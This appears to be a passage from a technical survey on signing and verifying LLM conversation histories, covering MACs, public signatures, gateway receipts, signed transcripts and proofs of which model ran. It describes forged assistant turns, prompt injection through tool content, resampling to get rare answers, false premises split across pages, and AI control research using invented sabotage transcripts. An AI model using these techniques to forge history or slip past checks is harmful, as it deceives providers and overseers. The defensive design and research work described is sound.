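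| A gateway converts messages to another format | The tag may be missing or no longer match | Carry the original message and tag alongside the converted version |

All but the first are hard to find, because the conversation can look identical on screen. Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics* lists similar accidents that cause cache misses, such as a reordered tool or a timestamp in the system prompt.

Reasoning signatures have already caused failures in widely used software. According to LiteLLM's *v1.63.0* release notes, the gateway had not returned the signature block when it streamed Claude's reasoning. The fix returned the block and gave the field the same name that Anthropic uses.

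*Thought Signatures Implementation for Gemini 3 Models*, a note by developers of the code editor Zed, describes Gemini 3 tool calls that failed through OpenRouter and GitHub Copilot. The first call ran, but the editor's next request left out the call's signature, so the API rejected the history. The fix is to save the signature with the call and send both back.

After invalid signatures caused follow-up requests to Claude models on GitHub Copilot to fail, OpenClaw fixed the problem by dropping the saved reasoning altogether. Green also ran into a signature error while setting up OpenClaw, which prompted the tests in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Dropping reasoning is easy but can hurt performance. When Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on the research task fell from 0.59 to 0.43, although two other models were unaffected.

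Provider-specific tags are especially difficult for software that supports many providers. The developer in *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts* used one internal message format for every provider and had deliberately left out fields that only one of them needed. With a common standard for tags, such software would need only one extra field.

The easiest solution is to use the provider's libraries. Google says its libraries handle signatures automatically if the developer uses the standard chat history. Developers who write their own code have to follow several rules, including not merging a signed part of a message with an unsigned one. When Gemini streams an answer without a function call, the signature may arrive in a part with empty text, which a harness could easily discard.

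Servers also alter messages. Anthropic, for example, combines consecutive assistant turns in a request into one. A provider that signs answers would have to check the signatures before combining turns, or a forger could attach unsigned text to a genuine answer.

Gateways can cause failures that the developer can't fix. OpenRouter passes Anthropic's errors on to the client without removing the affected reasoning, and it advises developers to add to a history but never edit it. A strict check would also expose gateways that shorten histories to save money. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial gateways with 25-turn conversations and other probes, and found silent model substitutions and poorer recall of earlier turns. Poor recall doesn't prove that a gateway removed messages, but with full-prefix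 tags, removing them would cause an error.

### Assistant turns that developers write

Some developers write assistant turns themselves as worked examples, such as a correctly formatted reply to a customer's email. They could move these examples to a separate field or label them as developer-written, but they would then have to check that the model still follows them as well as before.

Prefill served a similar purpose. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping introductions, producing formats such as JSON, and keeping a fictional character consistent. Developers can often use ordinary instructions instead, or structured outputs, which restrict the answer to a format they specify.

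Some software relied on prefill without its users realising. According to jcbjoe's bug report, *Tool calls fail on Claude 4.6 models*, tool calls in Pipecat, a framework for voice agents, stopped working because Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected requests that ended with an assistant message. The workaround was to add a blank message at the end. A strict signature check would probably reveal many more such dependencies.

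Regression tests are harder to accommodate. Before changing a system prompt, a developer might rerun 500 recorded conversations to see whether the answers get worse. Every recorded answer has a tag that covers the old prompt, so all 500 conversations would fail verification. The developer could generate new answers from the first message, but the conversations would then take different courses, and the developer could no longer compare answers to the same final question. The provider could offer a test mode that accepts these histories and labels the old answers as unverified, but the label might affect the model's behaviour, making the test an inaccurate guide to how the new prompt performs with real users.

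### Access for safety researchers

Safety researchers face a more serious version of this problem. Some evaluations give a model a transcript in which it appears to have started sabotaging a project, then test whether it continues. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted, often edit or replace the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues warn that these methods can give misleading results if the model recognises that someone has altered its earlier messages.

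Some researchers study how a model behaves after sabotage by giving it a conversation history with invented turns in which it has already committed sabotage. If these turns were labelled "unverified", the model might refuse to continue because of the label, and the researchers would learn little about how it behaves after real sabotage of its own. They therefore need to be able to send the model invented turns without a label.

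The provider could offer an exemption from the signature check to everyone or only to verified researchers. A general exemption is simple and open to students, small organisations and critics of the company. But a forger could use it too, so it would remove the protection against forgery by customers.

Verified access keeps the protection for all other accounts, but it gives the provider power over who can test its models. The provider might reject researchers who have embarrassed it, or take months to answer. An outside body could reduce this risk by approving researchers or hearing appeals. Similar access programmes already exist, and Green mentions being certified by OpenAI as a "cyber researcher". But Green is an established cryptographer, and less well-known researchers might find it harder to get approval.

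For the most capable models, verified access is probably the better choice, because a general exemption would defeat the purpose of signing. The provider could keep unlabelled invented turns available to everyone on older models, where the risk is lower. It would also have to stop exempt accounts from producing histories for others. It could do this by having each tag cover the account, so that answers from a research account fail the check on any other account. The provider should still record which turns are invented, so that it can investigate if someone steals a researcher's access key.

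## Signatures that outsiders can verify

A MAC is enough if only the provider checks its responses. If the provider signs them with a private key instead, anyone with the public key can check them.

A client could then check an answer as soon as it arrived and detect that a gateway had changed "Canberra" to "Sydney", without waiting for the history to return to the provider. A gateway could refuse to forward an altered history. An auditor could check saved sessions without the provider's help, and someone who receives a conversation from a friend could check it the same way.

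### Importing a history from another provider

Public signatures would also make it easier to move a session to another company's model. If a developer takes the conversation about Australia from provider A to provider B, B can look up A's public key and verify that A's model wrote "Canberra" without relying on the developer's word. B can then label the answer as a verified import, and the harness can keep it as an assistant turn instead of quoting it in a user message.

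A and B would have to agree on a canonical form beforehand, because B has to rebuild the exact bytes that A signed. Harnesses usually convert old messages to the new provider's format before sending them, but here the harness would have to send A's originals and leave the conversion to B. If A's signature covers the full prefix, B also needs A's system prompt and tool list, which the developer may have meant to replace.

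Matching accounts across providers is harder. Provider B can't tell which of its customers owns a given account at provider A, so a customer could import someone else's conversation. A signed export would solve this. The customer would log in to A and name an account at B, and A would sign the history for use with that account only.

B also needs a list of companies whose signatures it accepts. Without one, a forger could register a domain, publish a key there and sign "Sydney" as an AI company of their own. B must also learn quickly when a listed company revokes a key. In AEX, Guan's protocol for signed responses, each signer publishes its keys at a fixed address on its own website, and each verifier decides which signers to trust.

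Provider B shouldn't treat a turn imported from another provider as its own model's output, even if the signature verifies. A customer who wants a signed turn that B's model refuses to write can look for a provider whose model will write it. That turn would have a genuine signature and could still steer B's model.

### A redaction, step by step

A signature fails if anyone changes the text, even a gateway that the client trusts to change it. AEX handles this by having the intermediary sign a receipt that links the digest of what it received to the digest of what it passed on.

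Suppose a company's gateway removes phone numbers from answers. An employee asks who books travel for the Canberra office, and the model answers, "Call Priya on 0491 570 156."

1. The client sends the question with a random value and asks for an attestation. It computes *r*, a digest of the request and the random value.
2. The provider computes *o₁*, a digest of its complete response, and signs an origin receipt that contains *r* and *o₁*.
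3. The gateway verifies that receipt, replaces the number with "[removed]" and computes *o₂*, a digest of the new response.
4. The gateway signs a second receipt with *o₁* as the input, *o₂* as the output and a label for the policy it applied, such as "remove-phone-numbers/v1".
5. The gateway puts both receipts into a final attestation for *o₂*, signs that too and sends it with the redacted answer.
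6. The client computes *r* and *o₂* itself, verifies all three signatures, and confirms that it trusts both signers and that the digests link up.

If another party later changes "Priya" to "Peter", the client computes a different *o₂* and rejects the answer. Receipts for changed requests work similarly, and form a chain from the client's request to the one the provider ran. In Guan's prototype, verification took a median of 0.710 milliseconds for an unstreamed answer with one output receipt and 0.952 milliseconds with two request receipts.

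The client never sees the original answer, so it can't tell whether the gateway removed only the phone number. Guan states that a receipt doesn't prove that a change was correct, reasonable or minimal. A gateway that changed "Canberra" to "Sydney" under the phone-number label would produce an equally valid chain. But the gateway would have signed for the change, so anyone who kept the original could prove what it did.

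The client can also use the receipt to undo the redaction, a risk that Guan acknowledges, because *o₁* is a plain digest and the client knows everything in the original response except the phone number. Australian mobile numbers have eight unknown digits, which gives 100 million possibilities. At the hashing speed assumed earlier, one processor core could hash the response with each possible number and compare the results with *o₁* in about a minute, if the response is 300 bytes long. As with a deleted password, including a long random value in the original would prevent this, if the gateway removed it along with the number.

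Once a gateway changes a stream, AEX forbids the signed checkpoints that let a client verify part of an answer, so the client can't trust any of the text until the stream ends.

Receipts are less useful to a provider that checks returned histories. The provider could follow the chain from its own answer to the redacted one, but customers often run their own gateways, and a customer who runs one can sign a receipt for any change. Having the provider re-tag is still the better method for edits by customers.

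### Transcripts that the user and the provider both sign

Some disputes are between the user and the provider. Xing and colleagues designed VCT for conversations that may end up in court. They mention *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the plaintiffs submitted chat records as evidence that a model's output had contributed to harm. Such records are only as reliable as the seized device or company log they come from. Screenshots are easy to forge, and a sharing link shows whatever the server currently stores.

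A user could edit an exported conversation, and a malicious server could hide recent messages or show a user's phone and laptop different versions of the same account. If only the provider signed, the user could not pass off an edited conversation as genuine, but the provider could still sign a second, invented version. VCT requires both parties to sign a digest of the whole account, so neither can replace the record alone. The signatures prove nothing to a third party if the user and provider collude.

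VCT treats a question and its answer as one unit. Each unit contains the hash of the one before it, and asking for a new answer starts a branch. Merkle trees combine all the branches into the account digest, so a new message changes only the hashes on its path to the root. When a user deletes a conversation, VCT replaces the conversation's digest with a deletion marker that still commits to the earlier state, so nobody can later deny that the conversation existed.

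The user's devices each derive the same signing key, so the server never has to handle it. They also send each other the signed account digests over an encrypted channel. If the server has shown them conflicting versions, its signatures on those versions are evidence that it did.

To share part of a conversation, the user selects some question-and-answer pairs. VCT links them in a separate hash chain, and the user and the server both sign its last hash. The reader needs only the excerpt and the signatures to verify it, even if the user later deletes the original conversation.

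An excerpt can mislead even when every signature in it is valid. In the six-message conversation, the user could share only the first and last pairs, leaving out the question about the largest city. The reader would then see an answer naming Canberra as the capital, followed by one giving a population above five million for "there", which would seem to mean Canberra. Readers would need a visible mark wherever the excerpt skips something.

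If the provider signs the chained digest described earlier, users can disclose part of a conversation more simply. To share messages 3 and 4, the user sends both messages and *h₂*, the 32-byte digest of everything before them. The reader computes *h₃* and *h₄* and verifies the signature on message 4. This works only for an unbroken run of messages that ends with a signed answer. The reader also needs the other signed fields, including the account, so someone who sees two excerpts from the same person could easily connect them.

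In a Python prototype of VCT, the cryptography for the main operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. For 21 kilobytes of text, the security data added 0.9 per cent, or roughly 190 bytes. The larger burden is that the server has to track the state of each account and get the user's signature on every update, so VCT suits a chat application better than a stateless API.

### The IETF draft

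A common format for conversation records would help an auditor who examines agents from several companies. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposed one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

A record in this format contains a session's user messages, model answers, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and system events. An entry can point to a parent entry, which preserves branches. The software that creates the record puts it in an envelope and signs it with COSE, an IETF standard. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act and the payment card industry's security standard, and recommended keeping records for at least 12 months.

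If the harness creates and signs the record, the signature shows only what the harness recorded. A developer who controls the harness could record "Sydney" as the model's answer, whatever the model said, and sign it. The format allows extra fields, so a harness could include the provider's own signature on each answer. The auditor could then check the model's answers separately from the rest of the log.

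The proposal is far from being a standard. The February 2026 text was a first version by three individuals, and it expired on 29 August. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, and the IETF says they should be cited only as work in progress.

### Proof of which model ran

None of these signatures proves that a particular model produced the text. A provider could answer with a cheap model and sign the result under an expensive model's name. Song makes this objection to signed receipts in general, because the signer is the party the customer suspects.

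Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this, on 2 November 2026. The company had earlier promised a way of provably "signing" model outputs, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, but FlashProve does more than sign them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights lead to this answer, without disclosing anything else about them.

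Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and verifying it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model in ordinary serving software, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and lasts for about 16 million requests.

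That is fast for this field. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. But FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens of context, while the 200-turn session reaches about 400,000. It also proves the output of an integer version of the model, whereas providers normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token. A looser test allows for these differences but gives weaker proof.

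*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a competing system that covers entire replies, including random sampling. Its proofs gradually leak the model's weights, so it suits open-weight models. The table gives its results for Qwen2.5-32B.

| | Ed25519 signature | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The key's holder signed this text | The committed model chose one token, by default | The committed model produced the whole reply |
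| Tokens covered | Any number | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Size | 64 bytes | 18.78 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to verify | Under a millisecond | 21 s on one thread | 19 s on one core |
| Computing cost | Negligible | 72 to 94 times processing the text | 41 to 50 times processing the text |

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, aims to prove the floating-point computation that providers really run. Proving one reply from a very small model took about 103 times as long as generating it, so Song suggests proving only 1 per cent of responses.

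Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services, according to Ticong. FlashProve's code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact.

A provider doesn't need signatures that outsiders can verify, or proofs of inference, to check its own history. It already knows which model it ran, so it only has to check whether the text changed after leaving its servers, which a 32-byte MAC can show. A proof of inference also wouldn't solve the problem of forged histories. If a customer puts "Sydney" into the history, the provider can still correctly prove that its model gave the next answer to that altered input.

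Many customers don't need proof of inference. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic's concern that a routing service might secretly substitute another model to save money. A customer who trusts Anthropic could detect that with an ordinary signature over the answer and the model's name. Proof of inference becomes necessary when the customer doubts the provider itself, or when the provider fears that an intruder controls a server that can sign.

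### Reasons not to sign publicly

A company can't easily disown a response that carries a public signature. Models sometimes produce false, offensive or dangerous text, and a company can currently answer a screenshot of it by saying that it can't confirm the text is real. With a signature, anyone could confirm this for as long as the public key is available. A MAC doesn't have this effect, because outsiders can't check it.

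Users could also manufacture embarrassing quotes by asking the model to repeat a sentence. A signature that covered only the answer would look like the company's endorsement of that sentence. A full-prefix signature, which also covers the conversation before the answer, is fairer to the provider because readers can demand to see the request that led to the answer.

This permanence is the main attraction for people harmed by a model's advice, because the provider couldn't deny what its model wrote. The provider could also expose an edited transcript, because the signature would no longer match the text. But it couldn't disprove a wholly invented transcript, since the accuser could claim to have lost the signature.

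Privacy is the stronger objection, partly because users may not realise that they are giving up deniability. A full-prefix signature covers their messages as well as the model's. If someone steals and publishes a signed conversation about an illness or a crime, readers can verify that the provider received those messages under that account, and the user can no longer plausibly call it a fake. Deleting the conversation helps less than it appears to, because a surviving signed digest can authenticate any copy someone else has kept.

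Providers may also have an economic reason to avoid signatures that outsiders can verify. One customer could pay for an analysis of a contract and pass it on with the signature, and many others could rely on it without paying the provider. On this view, signing is technically easy, but providers avoid it because it would let people resell their answers.

This explanation seems weak. People already share unsigned answers freely, and most requests concern the customer's own code or documents, so nobody else would have the answer ready. The explanation also doesn't account for why providers haven't put a MAC on visible answers, since a MAC gives outsiders nothing to trade. Anthropic has also invested in FlashProve, whose proofs are just as easy to pass on. Distillation is a more plausible commercial worry, because someone selling a model's outputs as training data could use the signatures to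 prove the outputs were genuine.

A provider could avoid most of these problems by using a MAC for every answer and a public signature only on request. A user who wanted to publish a conversation or move it to another company would send it back to the provider. The server would check the MACs, sign the part the user chose, and store nothing. Private conversations would stay deniable. However, clients could no longer check their gateways immediately unless they asked for a signature with every answer.

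## Manipulations that valid tags leave open

A transcript passes the strictest check when every assistant turn has a valid full-prefix tag. As long as nobody has stolen the key, the provider then knows that its model wrote each of those turns for this account, at this position, in reply to exactly the messages before it. The tags don't show who wrote the other messages, whether anything in the transcript is true, or how many other answers the model gave at the same point.

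### User, system and tool messages

A full-prefix tag shows that the messages it covers were in the request, but it doesn't show who wrote them. An intruder in the harness could add "I'm the database administrator" to a user message, and the provider would sign the model's reply to it.

Someone other than the provider has to authenticate these messages, as *aiAuthZ* does with its five-field HMAC on each user message. The gateway that checks this tag also controls which tools an agent may use. It accepts each message's nonce (a random value) only once, so a resent copy fails even within the five-minute window. The first verified message ties the session to its user, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway then applies that user's permissions. The agent may read a claim that the owner approved a payment, but the claim does not change these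 permissions, which depend only on who signed the message.

In the evaluation, 15 models had access to dangerous tools in eight scenarios, adapted from a red-teaming study of live agents. A model failed a scenario if it made the dangerous call in any of five runs. Among the models that completed all eight, the refusal rate ranged from 38 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 100 per cent for Claude Fable 5. With the gateway, no dangerous call got through, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. This result is weak evidence about the signatures, because the test treated every caller as a non-owner and the rules deny those tools to non-owners.

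In a comparison on nine case studies, the full system blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked the details of each tool call but not the user's identity blocked four. In the other five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needs.

On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, the gateway used a list of approved payees to block all seven tool calls that served the attacker. Signatures played no part, because the malicious text reached the agent during the real user's session. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 100 to 80 per cent.

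A stateless client resends old messages, so a model provider would have to check the user's signature on each message once, when the message is new, and include the result in the data that the next assistant tag covers. The scheme protects an honest customer from impostors, but it doesn't protect the provider from a dishonest customer, because the customer issues the users' keys.

Other proposals extend signing to more kinds of text. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) signs each segment of a prompt together with labels for its type, source and trust rating. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) covers prompts that agents derive from earlier ones. Each derived prompt contains the earlier prompt's signature and a policy that the system makes more restrictive as it passes down the chain. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (2026), only signed instructions can authorise an action.

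The provider could tag the output of tools it runs itself, such as web search. Operators of other tools would have to sign their own output. A tag or signature would show where a result came from, but the result could still contain false information.

### Transcripts quoted inside other messages

The verifier checks only messages in the assistant role. If a user pastes an old chat into a user message, or a tool returns a web page that contains one, the quoted answers are part of that message's text and have no tag to check. An API that refused such text would also refuse requests to summarise a chat.

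The model should treat the quoted answers as someone else's text, but whether it does depends on how well it separates the roles in its input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* measured this separation with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role it assigns to each token. The researchers trained the probes on identical web text under different role labels, so the probes could not learn each role's style. In a test conversation, the model's reasoning scored an average of 85 per cent as reasoning, and the score was the same when the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text. Across four open models, text in a user's style scored 76 to 88 per cent as user text even under the tool label.

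A forger controls the style of a quotation, so these results weaken the case for a defence based on labels alone. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* argues that perfect prevention is mathematically impossible as long as instructions and data share one representation, unless the architecture enforces a separation.

Training still helps. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between message roles and raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. According to OpenAI, the model's score rose from 84 to 95 per cent on conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 86 per cent on conflicts between system and developer messages.

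Attacks hidden in text from tools remain harder to stop than direct ones. In August 2026, about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated tester succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 3.77 per cent of those hidden in tool content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Adding more labels may also cause problems. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 models on tasks with many levels of priority. The best scored 42.7 per cent, although the paper estimates that at least 80 per cent is attainable. Newer models may do better, but a provider that adds provenance labels to the existing roles should test whether its model can distinguish them.

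The most promising recent results come from *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang et al., 2026), which changes the architecture of a model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The method sorts tokens into trusted, untrusted and template channels, and each head learns a gate between 0 and 1 for each channel. The gate multiplies the head's attention to that channel before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. If a head attends equally to a user's instruction and one in a web page, a gate of 0.1 on the web page changes the split from 50–50 to about 91–9. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still read the page.

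The table compares this method with SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in data. The attack rows give the highest success rate among several automated attackers that had no access to the weights. The accuracy rows give scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
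| Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Attack success, Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| Accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy, Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |

An attacker with access to the weights could still succeed, but needed about three times as much computation. The gates also reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed on one agent benchmark from 33.7 to 18.3 per cent. ASIDE, the architecture that represents instructions and data differently, did much worse, almost entirely losing the ability to call tools when Shilov and colleagues adapted it to GPT-OSS-20B.

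These gates would help less with quoted transcripts than the table suggests. User messages are in the trusted channel by default, so a chat pasted into one would get full attention unless the software marked the pasted chat as untrusted. The training also teaches the model to ignore instructions in data but still use the data's content. A quoted answer can mislead without giving any instruction, for example by stating that the user has already proved their identity.

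The server could combine the two defences by putting any assistant turn without a valid tag in the untrusted channel. This would be harder for the model to overlook than a written warning, but nobody seems to have tested the combination.

### Choosing among genuine answers

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A client can send a request many times, keep the answer it prefers and continue the conversation from that answer. Every tag stays valid, because the model did write that answer after those messages.

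If the model answers "Sydney" with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one such answer in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, that chance is 1 per cent for one attempt, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300.

Selection is even more effective over several turns. Suppose a customer wants three unlikely answers in a row, each with a probability of 1 per cent. A single conversation without retries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing all three. But the customer can repeat each question until the model gives the wanted answer, then keep that answer and move on to the next question. This takes about 300 requests on average.

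Real attempts vary more in difficulty than the formula assumes. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for attacks that hid malicious instructions in a graphical interface operated by Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. The formula would predict 78.6 per cent after only about eight attempts, so some cases must be far harder than average. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 per cent. Selection makes rare answers easy to get, but it can't produce an answer the model never gives. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

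A provider could limit how many answers an account receives to the same messages. The server would keep a counter for each combination of account and chained digest *hᵢ₋₁*, which covers everything before the answer. With a limit of five, the chance of getting "Sydney" falls to 4.9 per cent, and the chance of getting all three unlikely answers to about one in 8,500. Opening more accounts is of limited help because each tag covers the account, so a customer can't get the first answer on one account and continue from it on another.

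A provider could limit how many times a user can request a response to the same question, but changing a single word in the question starts a new count. A strict limit would also affect honest users who ask for another answer, and agents that generate many solutions to a programming problem and keep the best one. A limit on total requests is harder to evade but affects even more honest use.

A record of branches is probably more useful than a strict limit. If the server already keeps a digest for every assistant turn, it can also store the preceding digest, which takes another 32 bytes per turn. It could then detect when a conversation continues from one of 300 answers to the same messages, and apply stricter safety checks or withhold risky tools.

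### The coverage theorem and false premises in pieces

Giovanny and colleagues tried to state formally what checks outside the model can catch. They classify an attack by the component it has to change: the stored history, outside content such as web pages, or the instructions in the current prompt. Their coverage theorem applies to attacks that work through a single change to one component in one turn. Under this theorem, digest checks block all such attacks on the stored history, and source checks block all those through outside content, without flagging clean sessions.

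For instructions, they argue informally that no check outside the model can work without false alarms. To determine what an instruction does to the model, the checker would have to run the model on it, which would expose the checker to the same attack.

The theorem is narrower than it sounds. Its claim to classify every single-change attack follows from how the researchers define the components. The proof for outside content covers only text whose source record is missing or wrong, so a false page from a hacked but approved website passes. The theorem also rests on assumptions that only partly fit a verifier run by the provider:

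| Assumption | Does it fit a provider's verifier? |
|---|---|
| The component that stores digests or signs is honest | Yes, because the provider runs it |
| The attacker has neither the keys nor the weights | Yes, if the model runs only on the provider's servers and no key leaks |
| The checker knows the latest genuine history | Only if the server stores the latest digest, since a tag is also valid on an older branch |
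| The checker has a list of expected sources | Usually not, because the customer chooses the tools |
| The attacker had no authority to make the change | Not for user, system and tool messages, which the customer may write |

The guarantee for stored history covers the model's own turns, except for removed endings. The guarantee for outside content applies only if the provider controls the sources.

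The researchers also prove that their checks fail when an attacker spreads a false premise over several harmless pieces. Suppose an agent reads three pages. One says that Sydney has a Parliament House, another that many countries have consulates in Sydney, and a third that national parliaments usually meet in the capital. All three are true (the parliament in Sydney is that of New South Wales), so checking each page separately finds nothing false. But a model that knew nothing else about Australia might conclude that Sydney is the capital. Once the model writes "Sydney", the provider tags the answer and accepts it as verified from then on.

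The checks flagged none of the 120 test sessions with composite attacks. When Giovanny and colleagues split a false premise into three pieces, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted it in 19.5 per cent of turns. The rate was 30.0 per cent with six pieces and 34.1 per cent with ten, though the difference between six and ten is within the margin of error. GLM-4.5-Air adopted the premise in 17.7 per cent of turns with six pieces. Composite attacks that used forged reasoning never worked on either model. Giovanny and colleagues also cite a separate study of agents' memories, in which attacks succeeded 43.8 per cent of the time with two pieces and 77.1 per cent with six.

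They conclude that catching these attacks requires monitoring the whole conversation or the model's internal state. However, they cite a conversation-monitoring detector by Leong that separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly in tests but flagged nearly all harmless use that followed the same general pattern as the attacks.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls its input, so they can skip any check. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still protect its customers from intruders by signing answers and checking histories on its own service, but it can't stop a forger from running the same weights elsewhere.

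Russinovich and Salem suggested building the check into the model itself. A MAC wouldn't work, because the secret key would have to be in the weights, which everyone can download. A digital signature requires only a public key in the model, but someone still has to sign the model's answers. If the private key is on the user's computer, the user can sign a forged answer such as "Sydney". If the developer keeps the key, even honest users have to send every answer to the developer for signing, and the developer can't easily tell whether the model wrote it.

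A neural network can contain a signature verifier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes one that returns its normal predictions if the signature is valid and useless output if it isn't. But the network has to be able to compute the normal predictions, so someone with the weights could probably remove the verifier and use the rest. Having the model recognise its own text instead would be much less reliable, as the tests by Wang and colleagues showed, and a user with the weights could train that ability away.

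Models also have a kind of built-in signature. For each token, a model computes a list of log-probabilities, one for every possible next token. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that these lists, treated as points in a high-dimensional space, lie on an ellipse determined by the model's parameters. Someone who knows the ellipse can check whether a list came from that model, and producing a valid list without knowing it is hard, so the ellipse works like the secret key of a MAC.

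But anyone can work out an open-weight model's ellipse from its weights. Even if the ellipse stays secret, each list is valid on its own, so someone could collect genuine lists from different answers and arrange them into a sentence the model never wrote. The check also needs the log-probabilities, which an ordinary saved conversation doesn't contain.
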